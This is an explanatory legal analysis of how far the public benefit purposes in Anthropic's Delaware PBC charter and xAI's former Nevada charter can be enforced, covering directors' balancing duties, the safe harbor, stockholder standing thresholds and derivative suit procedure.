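# Enforceability of the public benefit purposes in the charters of Anthropic and xAI

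## What is a public benefit corporation, and what would enforcing its purpose mean?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with a US state, names a benefit to the public. Its directors must weigh that benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests. Delaware created the form in 2013, and at first it was popular mainly with startups and other private companies that had a social mission. In August 2026, the law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that traded on public markets or planned to do so soon. A November 2026 Associated Press report lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems among them. All three are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known AI developers that use the form.

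A PBC's purpose has legal effect because it is part of the company's charter. Companies have long made public-spirited promises without legal force, such as the motto "Don't Be Evil" in Google's 2004 IPO prospectus. How much effect a PBC's purpose has, and for whom, depends partly on a short Delaware statute and partly on the ordinary company law that the statute builds on.

### Whom the directors of an ordinary company serve

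Founders create a corporation by filing a charter with a state, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware and the articles of incorporation in Nevada. Stockholders invest money in return for shares and elect a board of directors, which runs the business or oversees the executives who do. Lenders, suppliers and employees are first entitled to what their contracts promise, and stockholders get whatever is left. If a company is worth $100 million and owes $70 million, its stockholders have a claim to the remaining $30 million. They also receive any further gain in the company's value and bear losses before anyone else does.

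Directors therefore control property in which other people have the main stake, so the law makes them fiduciaries, who must use their power for someone else's benefit. A Delaware director owes the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care, which is roughly a duty to become properly informed before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which is a duty to act in good faith for the company and not for the director's own ends or a third party's.

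Delaware judges read the word "stockholders" strictly, as a case about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed a Meta stockholder's suit in the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears most disputes over company law. The plaintiff argued that sensible investors spread their money over many companies, so directors who serve "stockholders" must do what is best for the economy as a whole. His complaint relied on press reports of Meta's internal research, including evidence that Instagram use made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Laster assumed the plaintiff's factual claims were true, as a judge must at that stage of a case. He still found no breach, because Meta's directors owe their duties only to Meta's stockholders, and only as holders of Meta stock.

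Directors of an ordinary company may still treat employees, customers or neighbors well, but only if doing so also benefits the stockholders. Laster traces this rule through three decisions of the Delaware Supreme Court. In *Unocal* (1985), the court accepted that a board fighting off a hostile takeover could consider the effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community. In *Revlon* (1986), it added that such concern must bring "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". In *Gheewalla* (2007), it held that directors owe no fiduciary duties to creditors, even when the company is close to insolvency.

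*Revlon* shows how strict the rule can be. The cosmetics company's board had decided to sell, and two bidders were competing. The directors gave one of them deal terms that shut out the other, partly because it had promised to support the market price of notes that Revlon had recently issued. The court held that the directors had been disloyal. Once they had decided to sell, they had to get the best price for stockholders, a requirement lawyers call the Revlon duty. The noteholders were entitled only to what their contracts promised. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the duty for the Associated Press with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate.

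Boards have more room before a sale is in view. Courts defer to most business decisions, and a Delaware court long ago upheld a corporate gift to charity because the directors rationally believed it would help the company. But a board that openly put the public ahead of its stockholders, without arguing that this served long-term value, would breach its duties.

### What Delaware added in 2013

Laster closed his introduction in the Meta case by noting that founders who want directors to serve other ends can write those ends into the certificate of incorporation. The PBC is a ready-made way to do that. Governor Jack Markell signed the bill on July 17, 2013, and companies could use the form from August 1. The legislature had passed it with no votes against, according to the state's own announcement, Delaware News' *Governor Markell Signs Public Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013). Delaware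 was the 19th state to pass a law of this type, according to Foley Hoag's *Delaware Enacts Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013). Its law mattered more than the earlier 18 because so many large American companies are incorporated there.

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law govern public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 361 makes a PBC subject to all the ordinary rules except where these sections add to them or change them. So a PBC has the same kind of board and stockholders, and the same duties of care and loyalty, as any other Delaware corporation, plus some additional requirements.

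Section 362 contains the definition. A PBC is a for-profit corporation that is meant to produce one or more public benefits and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its charter must do two things:

- state in its heading that the company is a public benefit corporation; and
- identify, in the clause that sets out the company's business or purpose, "one or more specific public benefits" for the company to promote.

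A public benefit is a positive effect on some category of people, entities, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect may be artistic, charitable, cultural, economic, educational, environmental, literary, medical, religious, scientific, technological or of another kind. Reducing a negative effect also qualifies, so a company in a harmful industry can adopt doing less harm as its public benefit.

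The statute requires a "specific" public benefit but contains no test of how specific it must be. Two Delaware lawyers, Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), advise companies in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* to choose a benefit narrower than a general wish to do good, yet broad enough that they will not need to amend the charter whenever their plans change. For example, the charter of a company that feeds schoolchildren should refer to children receiving nutritious meals, not to the company's current method of providing them. This is sensible advice for the company, but a broader benefit makes it harder for a stockholder to show later that the company broke its word. The two lawyers themselves consider the specific benefit important for accountability, because outsiders can check it more easily than they can check whether a company does society good overall.

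Directors must balance the stated benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company materially affects, and the benefit does not outrank the others. This is still a large change from the ordinary rule, especially when a company is for sale. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), the Court of Chancery held in July 2026 that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not maximize stockholder value, which no court had decided before. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered who the buyer was as well as what he offered.

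A company's PBC status can be easy to overlook. The 2013 law required a company's name to show that it was a PBC, but the current section 362 makes this optional. A company that leaves the words out of its name must tell the people to whom it issues shares that it is a PBC, unless it issues them in a registered public offering or its shares already trade publicly. Stock certificates and notices of stockholder meetings must still state that the company is a PBC.

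### Nonprofits, B Corps and other states' benefit corporations

Three other things have similar names or aims, and each differs from a Delaware PBC in a way that affects enforcement.

A nonprofit has no stockholders who share in its profits, and state officials can step in to protect its charitable purpose. When OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, planned to restructure, former employees and other charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect that purpose by blocking the plan, as Fortune (2025) reported. The PBC statute gives no public official a comparable role. Section 363 also bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC, though a nonprofit can control one. Under the plan that OpenAI announced in May 2025, its nonprofit board would control a new PBC. In New York and California, "public benefit corporation" can also mean a type of nonprofit.

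A "B Corp" is a company certified by B Lab, a nonprofit founded in 2006, as meeting its social and environmental standards. According to B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023), applicants had to score at least 80 points on a questionnaire, have a public profile, and recertify every three years. A company can be a PBC without certification, and B Lab's *What's the difference between a Certified B Corp and a benefit corporation* states that benefit corporations need not meet its standards. PBC status imposes legal duties on a company but does not involve a score. Certification adds outside checking, though it gives no one the right to sue under the PBC statute.

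The public benefit corporation most closely resembles the benefit corporation that exists in most other states. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and many states followed a model text that B Lab had promoted. B Lab treats the two forms as essentially the same, though they differ in detail.

| | Delaware public benefit corporation | Benefit corporation under the model law |
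|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One or more specific benefits that the company chooses, along with responsible and sustainable operation | A general benefit: a material positive impact on society and the environment |
| Directors' duty | Balance stockholders' money, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the stated benefit | Consider the effect of decisions on a list of groups and interests, such as workers, suppliers and the environment |
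| Report | To stockholders, at least every two years | To stockholders and the public, every year |
| Outside standard | Optional | Compulsory, though the company picks the standard and needs no audit |

Nevada, where xAI incorporated, has its own benefit corporation law. The Decoder quotes xAI's stated purpose as a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which followed the general pattern almost word for word. On paper, the public learns more from a company under the model law, while a Delaware charter is more likely to contain a promise precise enough to test.

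### Five questions inside the word "enforceable"

Enforcing a promise means making someone keep it, or pay for breaking it, against their will. In 1943 Justice Felix Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court wrote that calling a person a fiduciary "only begins" the analysis. A court must still ask to whom the person owes the duty, what the duty is, how the person breached it, and what follows from the breach. Laster organized his opinion in the Meta case around these four questions. They also apply to a PBC's purpose, along with a fifth that arises because companies can rewrite their charters.

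1. Is the promise definite enough to break? If a company promises to feed schoolchildren and stops serving meals, anyone can see the breach. A promise to benefit humanity through the responsible development of advanced AI, which is roughly Anthropic's, leaves far more room for argument, since its directors could sincerely describe most business plans as serving it.

2. Who may complain? Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim standing. The people who lose when a company breaks a promise are often not the people who have standing to sue over it. The creditors in *Gheewalla* had a real grievance and still could not sue the directors directly for breach of fiduciary duty. The public whose benefit a charter names could be in a similar position.

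3. What must they prove? Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test that a court applies afterward. The second is usually more forgiving. A board can therefore fall short of its duty in a way that most observers would recognize and still win in court.

4. What can a court order? Damages make directors or the company pay. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it. In *Revlon* the court refused to let the favored bidder enforce its special deal terms, and that mattered more than money would have. Neglect of a public purpose fits awkwardly with damages, because the loss falls mainly on people outside the company.

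5. Can the company delete the promise first? A charter is a document that a company and its stockholders can amend. If they can remove the purpose before anyone sues, and without outsiders noticing, then favorable answers to the other four questions are worth much less.

A purpose can do well on four of these and still be of little use in court because of the fifth. For example, nobody may have standing to enforce a precise purpose, or a purpose may be too vague to enforce even if everybody has standing.

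Anthropic and xAI make a useful pair because only Anthropic has kept its PBC status. It was still a PBC when its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's public benefit commitment is still in force, and thousands of new stockholders might in principle try to enforce it. xAI, which Musk started in 2023, gave up its Nevada PBC status in May 2024 without an announcement, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A year later, Fortune still named it alongside Anthropic as an AI company that had chosen to be a PBC.

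## What must the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation do?

Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the corporation's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Under subsection (b), directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, and they have a defense when their balancing is challenged. Subsection (c) limits their liability if they fail to balance these interests. Together, subsections (b) and (c) remove most of the risk that a director will lose a lawsuit over the duty in subsection (a).

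### Subsection (a): balancing three interests

Under the current Delaware Code, the board "shall" run the company in a way that balances stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company materially affects, and the public benefit stated in its charter. The word "shall" makes this balancing mandatory, so a board may not consider profit alone. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2023), in *Insights from Experience Acquiring Public Benefit Corporations*, likewise advises that directors must consider all three.

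A company affects more people than its purpose is meant to help. If a company's purpose is to feed schoolchildren, the children are the beneficiaries, but the company also affects its cooks, its suppliers and the towns where it operates. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as examples of those affected. The interests of affected people can conflict with the purpose as well as with profit. If the company raises its cooks' pay, it may have to serve fewer meals.

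Subsection (a) does not weight or rank the interests that directors must balance. *Strange Creatures* (Lacovara 2011) records that in June 2011 both houses of New York's legislature passed a benefit corporation bill under which the public benefit purpose "shall control over any inconsistent purpose". Delaware's law, passed two years later, had no such rule. A Delaware board can therefore give the most weight to profit in one decision and to the public benefit purpose in the next.

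A court would also find it hard to check how a board balanced the three interests, because they have no common unit. *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (Alexander, Hamermesh et al., 2014), which discusses how to price shares when a PBC is sold, illustrates the problem with an imaginary food truck company that gives a poor child a beef sandwich for every one it sells. To put a dollar value on the gift, a court would have to estimate how much better a child learns on a full stomach, and perhaps subtract the harm from a high-fat diet. Alexander and his colleagues thought a court would be unlikely to try. A judge reviewing the board's balancing would face the same difficulty.

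### Subsection (b): no duty to the beneficiaries, and a safe harbor

Under the first half of subsection (b), a director does not have "any duty to any person" because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects that person. If the meals stop, neither the schoolchildren nor the cooks can sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty. Alexander and colleagues conclude that PBC directors owe their fiduciary duties only to stockholders, so the benefits depend on the stockholders' goodwill. Even a stockholder needs a minimum shareholding to sue over the balance.

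The second half of (b) is the safe harbor, which covers any decision that involves the balance. A director counts as having satisfied his or her duties to the stockholders and the corporation if the decision meets three conditions:

- It was informed. The Code does not define the word, but Delaware directors must ordinarily gather the important information that is reasonably available before they decide.
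- It was disinterested, which means that the director had no conflict of interest in the outcome.
- It was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

A decision fails the last condition only if no sensible person would have approved it, so a decision can be unwise, unpopular and expensive and still pass. In the first written decision on the safe harbor, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) compared this condition to the test for corporate waste, which a plaintiff can rarely meet.

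A director can meet all three conditions without having struck the right balance. The first two concern how the director reached the decision, and the third excludes only absurd results.

### Subsection (c): stock ownership and damages

Under the first sentence of (c), a director's stock ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest over the balance, unless it would also create one at an ordinary corporation. It might do so if, for example, the director held a special class of shares that stood to gain from a deal at the other stockholders' expense. The rule matters because many directors own shares in the company they run, and founders often own a lot of them. A founder with 10% of a company gains personally whenever the board favors profit over the purpose. If that gain counted as a conflict, founders would lose the safe harbor in many of the decisions for which they most need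 it.

The second sentence of (c) concerns directors' financial liability and depends on another part of Delaware law, section 102(b)(7), which allows a company to put an exculpation clause in its charter. The clause frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, such as approving a deal without reading the documents, but it cannot do so for disloyalty or bad faith. Whether a director could have to pay anything therefore often depends on whether the conduct was careless or disloyal.

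Without subsection (c), a board that ignored its company's purpose might be found to have acted in bad faith, which an exculpation clause cannot cover. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance, and Delaware courts can treat a complete failure to attempt a known duty as bad faith. Cook thought it "conceivable" that a stockholder could allege bad faith in this way. But under (c), unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of section 102(b)(7) if there is no conflict of interest. The failure is then at most carelessness, which the exculpation clause covers, so even if a stockholder proves that directors never balanced anything, the directors will usually owe no damages.

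The same sentence also protects directors' indemnification, which is the company's payment of their expenses when someone sues them over their work. Section 145 generally requires a director to have acted in good faith to be indemnified. Under subsection (c), a director without a conflict of interest does not fail that requirement merely by failing to balance.

Under the 2013 law, a company had this protection only if it wrote it into its charter. Delaware reversed that default in an act that became law on July 16, 2020, according to Fisch and Solomon, so a company now has the protection unless it opts out in its charter.

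The safe harbor protects directors more fully than exculpation does, because a director inside it has not breached any duty. An exculpated director may have breached a duty but owes no damages. Cook pointed out that this difference also affects outsiders, since a lender or buyer who knowingly helps directors breach a duty can be liable even when a charter clause excuses the directors. If the safe harbor applies, the outsider has not helped with a breach, because there was none.

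### What a stockholder can still use

Directors with a conflict of interest cannot use the safe harbor, and subsection (c) does not keep their failure to balance from counting as disloyalty. It is unclear whose conflict matters. Cook noted that the phrase "absence of a conflict of interest" could refer only to the directors who made the decision or to the whole board. On the narrower reading, a company with one conflicted director could avoid the problem by giving the decision to a committee of the others.

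Directors who decided without informing themselves also lose the safe harbor. Their exculpation still applies, so a stockholder could prove a breach and collect no damages from them.

Exculpation protects directors only from damages, so a judge could in principle still block a decision or order the board to make it again properly. Alexander and colleagues doubted that a judge would impose a particular balance of interests, because the court would then have to supervise the directors for a long time.

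Section 365(c) may also leave a gap. Section 102(b)(7) does not allow exculpation for knowing violations of law or for bad faith, but section 365(c) mentions only bad faith and disloyalty. A stockholder could argue that directors who deliberately refused to balance knowingly violated section 365(a). That argument is untested, and a court might well reject it because accepting it would defeat the purpose of section 365(c).

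A charter can opt out of subsection (c). Stockholders can then claim that the directors ignored the purpose in bad faith, and the directors may be liable for damages if a stockholder proves it.

### One decision, taken both ways

Suppose that two fictional AI labs, Alder and Birch, are Delaware PBCs. Each charter commits its lab to developing AI safely for the public's benefit, includes an ordinary exculpation clause, and does not opt out of (c). Each lab has 1 billion shares at $100, making it worth $100 billion.

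Suppose each lab has just finished a new model that gives dangerous instructions in 1 of every 200 test conversations. Six more months of work would probably make this much rarer. The delay would cost the lab $2 billion in profit, because some customers would sign with a competitor. That is $2 a share, or 2% of the company's value.

Alder's board waits, and a fund whose 20 million shares are worth $40 million less sues. The directors had read the testers' report, an estimate of the lost profit, and a summary of what customers wanted, so their decision was informed. None of them profits from the delay. Alder's founder owns 10% of the company and lost $200 million by voting to wait, so her financial interest was the same as the fund's. The fund would therefore have to show that no sensible person would give up 2% of the company's value to fix a known danger at a company whose stated purpose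 is safety, and it would almost certainly lose.

Alexander and colleagues considered a much larger sacrifice. In their example, the board of a religious film and game company accepts $41 a share from a buyer that it trusts to respect the company's faith, and turns down $50 from a buyer that may expand into combat games. The stockholders give up 18% of the higher price. The four lawyers still thought it "nearly impossible" for a court to second-guess the board's trade-off between money and belief.

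Birch's board releases its model at once. Its directors had read the same kinds of documents and concluded that monitoring could control the problem, that customers would benefit from having the model sooner, and that some of the $2 billion could pay for safety research. Another fund, which bought 20 million Birch shares because of the company's purpose, sues. The board's decision was informed too. Birch's founder also owns 10%, and the decision she voted for made her $200 million richer, but under (c) her shares alone do not make her conflicted. The board could count the $2 billion because stockholders' financial interests are one of the three things it has to balance. The fund would have to show that no sensible person would have released the model, and it would probably lose as well.

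Alexander and colleagues also imagined a board that neglects its purpose. A pet food company's stated benefit is to support no-kill animal shelters, and it gives them a third of what it produces. New owners cut the share to 5% and make up some of the difference with cheaper food, which the company must buy from its new parent at 20% above wholesale. The lawyers thought that the founders, even if they held stock in the new parent, would be "hard-pressed" to challenge the balance the board struck. This case is more blatant than Birch's, although the purchases from the parent might raise a separate conflict-of-interest question.

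Both labs would probably win, but Alder is more likely to be sued. Its stockholders have a reason to sue because they lost money, while the Birch fund made $40 million from the decision it objects to. The fund would also struggle to show damages. If it sued on Birch's behalf, it would be suing for a company that had just earned an extra $2 billion. Birch would have no loss to recover unless the model later led to lawsuits or drove customers away.

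Different facts at Birch would change the analysis:

| Change to the facts | Does the safe harbor apply? | Could directors owe damages? |
|---|---|---|
| The board approves the release in a ten-minute call, without any report on safety, customers or profit | Probably not, because the decision was uninformed | Probably not, because the exculpation clause covers carelessness |
| One director will get a $30 million bonus only if the model comes out this year | Not for that director | Yes, for that director, if the company suffers a loss |
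| The directors deliberately ignore the purpose, and the charter opts out of (c) | Probably not | Yes, if the company suffers a loss |

### Is the duty a shield or an obligation?

Some lawyers treat the balancing requirement mainly as protection for directors, which lets them favor the public benefit purpose without fear of their stockholders but does not make them do so. Others treat it as an obligation that directors can breach by neglecting the purpose.

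Some of the history supports the shield reading. Frederick Alexander, the lead writer of the 2014 article, chaired the bar committee that recommends changes to Delaware's corporation law when B Lab first approached it. *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (Alexander 2016) describes the committee's first reaction as "far from positive". Its members thought the change would give boards too much discretion, which managers could abuse to fight off hostile takeovers. They would have had little reason to worry if they had expected the new duty to bind directors tightly. Wilson Sonsini also describes the law as a way to give corporations flexibility.

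The law professor Greenfield (2014) doubted in *A Skeptic's View* that directors needed much of a shield, arguing that an ordinary board can already choose to pay its workers more or cut pollution without fear of legal recourse. If Alder were an ordinary corporation, its board could probably defend the delay by pointing to the lawsuits and bad publicity that a dangerous model would bring. Because Alder is a PBC, its board can also say openly that it delayed the model to protect the public. The shield matters most when a company is for sale, because of the Revlon duty.

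But the statute's wording suggests that the legislature wanted to do more than give directors permission. It used "shall" in (a). It also referred in (c) to a "failure to satisfy" the balancing requirement, and in section 367 to lawsuits that "enforce" it, and those phrases make sense only if directors can violate the requirement.

Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, made the best-known case for requiring directors to balance interests in a 2014 article. Many states have "constituency statutes", which allow boards to consider employees, customers and others. Strine thought these laws achieve little. According to Posner's (2014) summary, he reasoned that only stockholders can vote, inspect the company's records or sue, so directors have little incentive to put anyone else first. He preferred Delaware's law because it makes balancing mandatory and stockholders can sue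 to enforce it.

Strine's own account also contains both readings. In the abstract posted on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance as *Making It Easier for Directors To "Do The Right Thing"* (2014), he wrote that the statute would give managers "more ability" to do the right thing and also impose "an enforceable duty" to do it. He accepted that the safe harbor protects directors who balance competing interests in good faith. He also thought the model would work only if socially responsible funds were willing to put their consciences ahead of short-term gains. In the example above, the Birch fund would have to sue over a decision that made it $40 million.

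One of the protections Strine relied on was the 2013 law's requirement of a two-thirds stockholder vote to change a company's commitment to its purpose. The current section 363 has no such requirement.

Alexander and colleagues suggested a way for courts to review the outcome without weighing the purpose against money. A court could defer to the board on how to divide value between stockholders and the public, but ask whether the board had acted reasonably to secure the most value overall. In their religious company example, the directors gave up about $9 million to protect the company's values. The stockholders were certain to lose that money, but the benefit was uncertain because it depended on a promise from the future chief executive that would last only as long as he kept the job. Similarly, if Alder's board delayed its model for six months and did no safety work during the delay, its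 stockholders would lose $2 billion and the public would gain almost nothing.

This approach does not fit well with subsection (b), which protects the director's whole decision and does not separate the size of the total from how the board divides it. The court in *Drakes Landing* left open whether closer review might apply when control of a PBC changes hands.

Lacovara, then a law student at Columbia, proposed the strictest version of the obligation. He argued that directors of benefit corporations owe a "duty of obedience" to the company's purpose, as nonprofit directors do, in addition to the duties of care and loyalty. He reasoned that the state laws of the time made public benefit part of the corporation's purpose, and that some called it an obligation. He also compared stockholders to people who set up a trust and name its beneficiaries. Several of the laws excluded duties to those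 beneficiaries, but Lacovara argued that they excluded only duties to *persons*, not a duty to the purpose itself.

Lacovara was writing before Delaware passed its law. He argued that stockholders could sue over disobedience on the company's behalf because the duty runs to the corporation. The first half of section 365(b) leaves some room for this argument, since it excludes only a duty to "any person". But under the second half, a director who meets the safe harbor's conditions has satisfied his or her fiduciary duties to the corporation, presumably including obedience. Section 365(a) also requires directors to balance the purpose against two other interests, so a director who simply obeyed the purpose, regardless of the effect on stockholders or employees, would be violating it.

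The text fits best with an obligation that covers how directors decide but leaves them very free in what they decide. A board breaches it by failing to consider the purpose, and hardly ever by giving the purpose too little weight. Wachtell Lipton similarly warns clients that the form is "not a free pass" and advises boards to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests. A careful board can do this and still choose profit nearly every time. A company that wants to bind its directors more tightly can opt out of subsection (c), so it matters whether Anthropic's charter does.

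## Who can sue when the purpose is neglected, and what can a court order?

Only stockholders can sue the directors of a Delaware PBC for failing to balance the interests in section 365(a), and section 367 requires them to own a minimum amount of stock. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, they must together own at least 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million minimum is the lower of the two at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

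Stockholders of ordinary companies face no such minimum. The open casebook H2O's *DGCL § 327* notes that a holder of any number of shares may bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. The same rule applies at a PBC when the claim does not concern the balance. The owner of a single Anthropic share could sue a director who steered a contract to his own firm, but not a board that ignored the company's purpose.

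### From derivative suits to every type of suit

The threshold provision originally mentioned only derivative suits, in which the claim belongs to the company and the company receives any money the directors pay. Justia's *Derivative suits* (2019) reproduces the older text, under which stockholders who met the threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit" over the directors' duty. The text did not mention individual suits, which stockholders bring over harm to their own rights, such as the right to an honest vote on a merger. A person with ten shares could argue that the threshold did not apply to an individual suit, and the company could reply that the legislature had named the only type of suit it meant to allow.

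The 2020 act that strengthened directors' protection under section 365(c) also settled this argument against small stockholders. The current Delaware Code bars "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs meet the threshold. The new wording may help large stockholders, because it implies that they can bring an individual suit over the balance, which avoids the hardest procedural step in a derivative suit.

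Most suits over a neglected purpose would probably be derivative. Delaware courts classify a suit by who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. When a company neglects its purpose, the harm falls mainly on outsiders, and any harm to stockholders usually reaches them through the company.

### The threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion in May 2026 after it raised $65 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. At that valuation, a 2% stake was worth $19.3 billion. Only the largest investors, or many smaller ones together, could have owned that much stock.

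Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, about 20,600 shares are worth $2 million. Listing therefore cut the threshold from $19.3 billion to $2 million, a factor of about 10,000.

| Situation | Applicable test | Stock the plaintiffs need |
|---|---|---|
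| Private, at a valuation of $965 billion | 2% of the shares | $19.3 billion |
| Listed, at the $83 offering price | $2 million | About 24,100 shares |
| Listed, at the first-day close of about $97 | $2 million | About 20,600 shares |
| Listed, if the price fell to $50 | $2 million | 40,000 shares |

Without the $2 million alternative, the threshold would have risen to $30 billion, which is 2% of Anthropic's expected $1.5 trillion valuation, as reported in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If Anthropic ever left the stock exchange, the 2% test would apply again.

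Many pension funds and hedge funds can easily buy $2 million of stock, and some early employees may already own that much. Most individual investors cannot, but they can pool their shares, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* points out. At the first-day closing price, 206 people with 100 shares each would reach the threshold. The threshold depends on shares, not votes, so the founders' Class F share, which gives them just over half of the ordinary vote, cannot keep other investors from reaching it.

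### People who cannot sue

Anthropic's customers cannot sue over how its directors balance the public benefit against other interests, and neither can employees who own no stock, including those who hold only unexercised options. Someone harmed by an AI model may have other claims against the company, such as breach of contract, but those claims do not depend on its purpose. Although Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, almost no one can sue as a beneficiary.

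A director who believes the rest of the board has abandoned the purpose cannot sue as a director. In a case about Troy Corporation, a private company, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director bring the equivalent of a derivative suit. It reasoned that stockholders could already sue over any breach of fiduciary duty and that the legislature had not given directors the same right. To sue, the director would have to own enough stock or find stockholders who do. Whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could sue depends on its own stock and governing documents.

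### What a state attorney general could do

Section 367 has no exception for public officials, so a state pension fund with $2 million of Anthropic stock could sue over the balance only as a stockholder. Section 284 separately gives Delaware's attorney general the power to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers, privileges or franchises. If the court agrees, it can appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the company.

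According to H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), charter revocation is rare and applies only to severe and continual crimes. Its example is Backpage, a classified advertising company whose charter Delaware revoked in 2018 after it repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. One could argue that a company misuses its privileges when it takes the PBC form and then disregards the purpose, but that conduct is much less serious. Revocation would also be a strange way to protect a public purpose, since it would close the company meant to pursue it.

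In a revocation case, the court might be able to order something milder than revocation, such as a change to some practice, because Section 283 allows injunctions in proceedings under the same chapter "as justice and equity shall require". Section 124 also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a company from doing business that its charter does not authorize. That would rarely help, because a PBC's charter can authorize any lawful business alongside the stated benefit, and a company that develops AI carelessly is still in the business its charter permits.

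Outsiders have also lost a formal way to prompt the attorney general to act. According to Justia's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2016), the attorney general could then act on his or her own motion or "upon the relation of a proper party", meaning at the request of someone with a suitable interest. The current section omits those words. Anyone can still write to the attorney general, who decides whether to act.

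Justia's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023) contains another route to revocation. A writ of mandamus orders someone to perform a clear legal duty, and if a company disobeys one for 30 days, a party to that case can notify the attorney general, who must then take action. Balancing three interests probably involves too much judgment to count as a clear duty, so this route is also unlikely to help.

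### Holding stock at the right time

The fund in the earlier Birch example owned 20 million of the company's 1 billion shares, or exactly 2%, so it meets the threshold whether or not Birch is listed. Section 367 also requires the fund to follow the ordinary rules for derivative suits.

Under section 327, a derivative plaintiff must have owned stock at the time of the transaction it complains about, or have received the stock later by operation of law, such as through an inheritance (full text in FindLaw's *Stockholder's derivative action; allegation of stock ownership*, 2026). The rule stops people from buying stock in order to sue over misconduct they have already noticed. Investors who first bought Anthropic stock in the offering therefore cannot bring a derivative suit over the company's earlier decisions.

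Early investors and employees can sue if they still own their stock. The ownership threshold is measured by what plaintiffs own on the day they file, so listing made it easier to challenge old decisions as well as new ones. As the two sections are worded, someone who owned one share when the board made its decision could buy the other 20,599 needed to meet the threshold before suing.

Courts sometimes make exceptions to the timing rule. Morris James (2022), a Delaware law firm, describes a case in which investors had bought their stock after some of the alleged wrongs. They relied on a doctrine that lets a court hear such a claim to prevent a "complete failure of justice". The Court of Chancery observed that courts had applied the doctrine when plaintiffs had no other way to remedy the harm.

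A derivative plaintiff must also keep its stock until the case ends. A court opinion on Leagle explains that a stockholder who loses its stock in a merger usually loses the right to continue the suit. So if a buyer acquired all of Birch for cash, the fund's suit over the model release would normally end, even if the model was still in use. The fund might be able to challenge the merger itself, but that would be a different claim.

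### The demand on the board

A derivative claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. Court of Chancery Rule 23.1 therefore requires a plaintiff to ask the board to bring the case or to explain, with specific facts, why asking would be futile. If the plaintiff asks and the board refuses, courts usually defer to the refusal as they would to any other business decision, so most plaintiffs argue that asking would be futile.

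The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test in a 2021 case about Facebook, *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*. A court looks at each director on the current board and asks whether he or she:

- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct;
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it; or
- lacks independence from someone who did or does.

The plaintiff can skip the demand only if the answer to at least one of these questions is yes for at least half of the directors.

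This test is very hard to pass in a suit over balancing, because the safe harbor and exculpation mean that directors rarely face a substantial likelihood of liability. If Birch has nine directors, including the one with the $30 million bonus, the fund would need similar facts about four more. Otherwise, a judge would probably dismiss the case without deciding whether the board had done any balancing.

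A charter that opts out of section 365(c) would make this step easier for stockholders, because directors at risk of damages would have a personal reason not to authorize a lawsuit against themselves. The opt-out would also help stockholders recover money once they were in court.

### Finding out what the board did

A stockholder needs evidence from inside the company to argue futility with specific facts. Section 220 gives every stockholder, regardless of the size of their holding, the right to inspect company documents for a proper purpose by making a books-and-records demand. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that the Delaware Supreme Court has repeatedly urged stockholders to use this right before suing.

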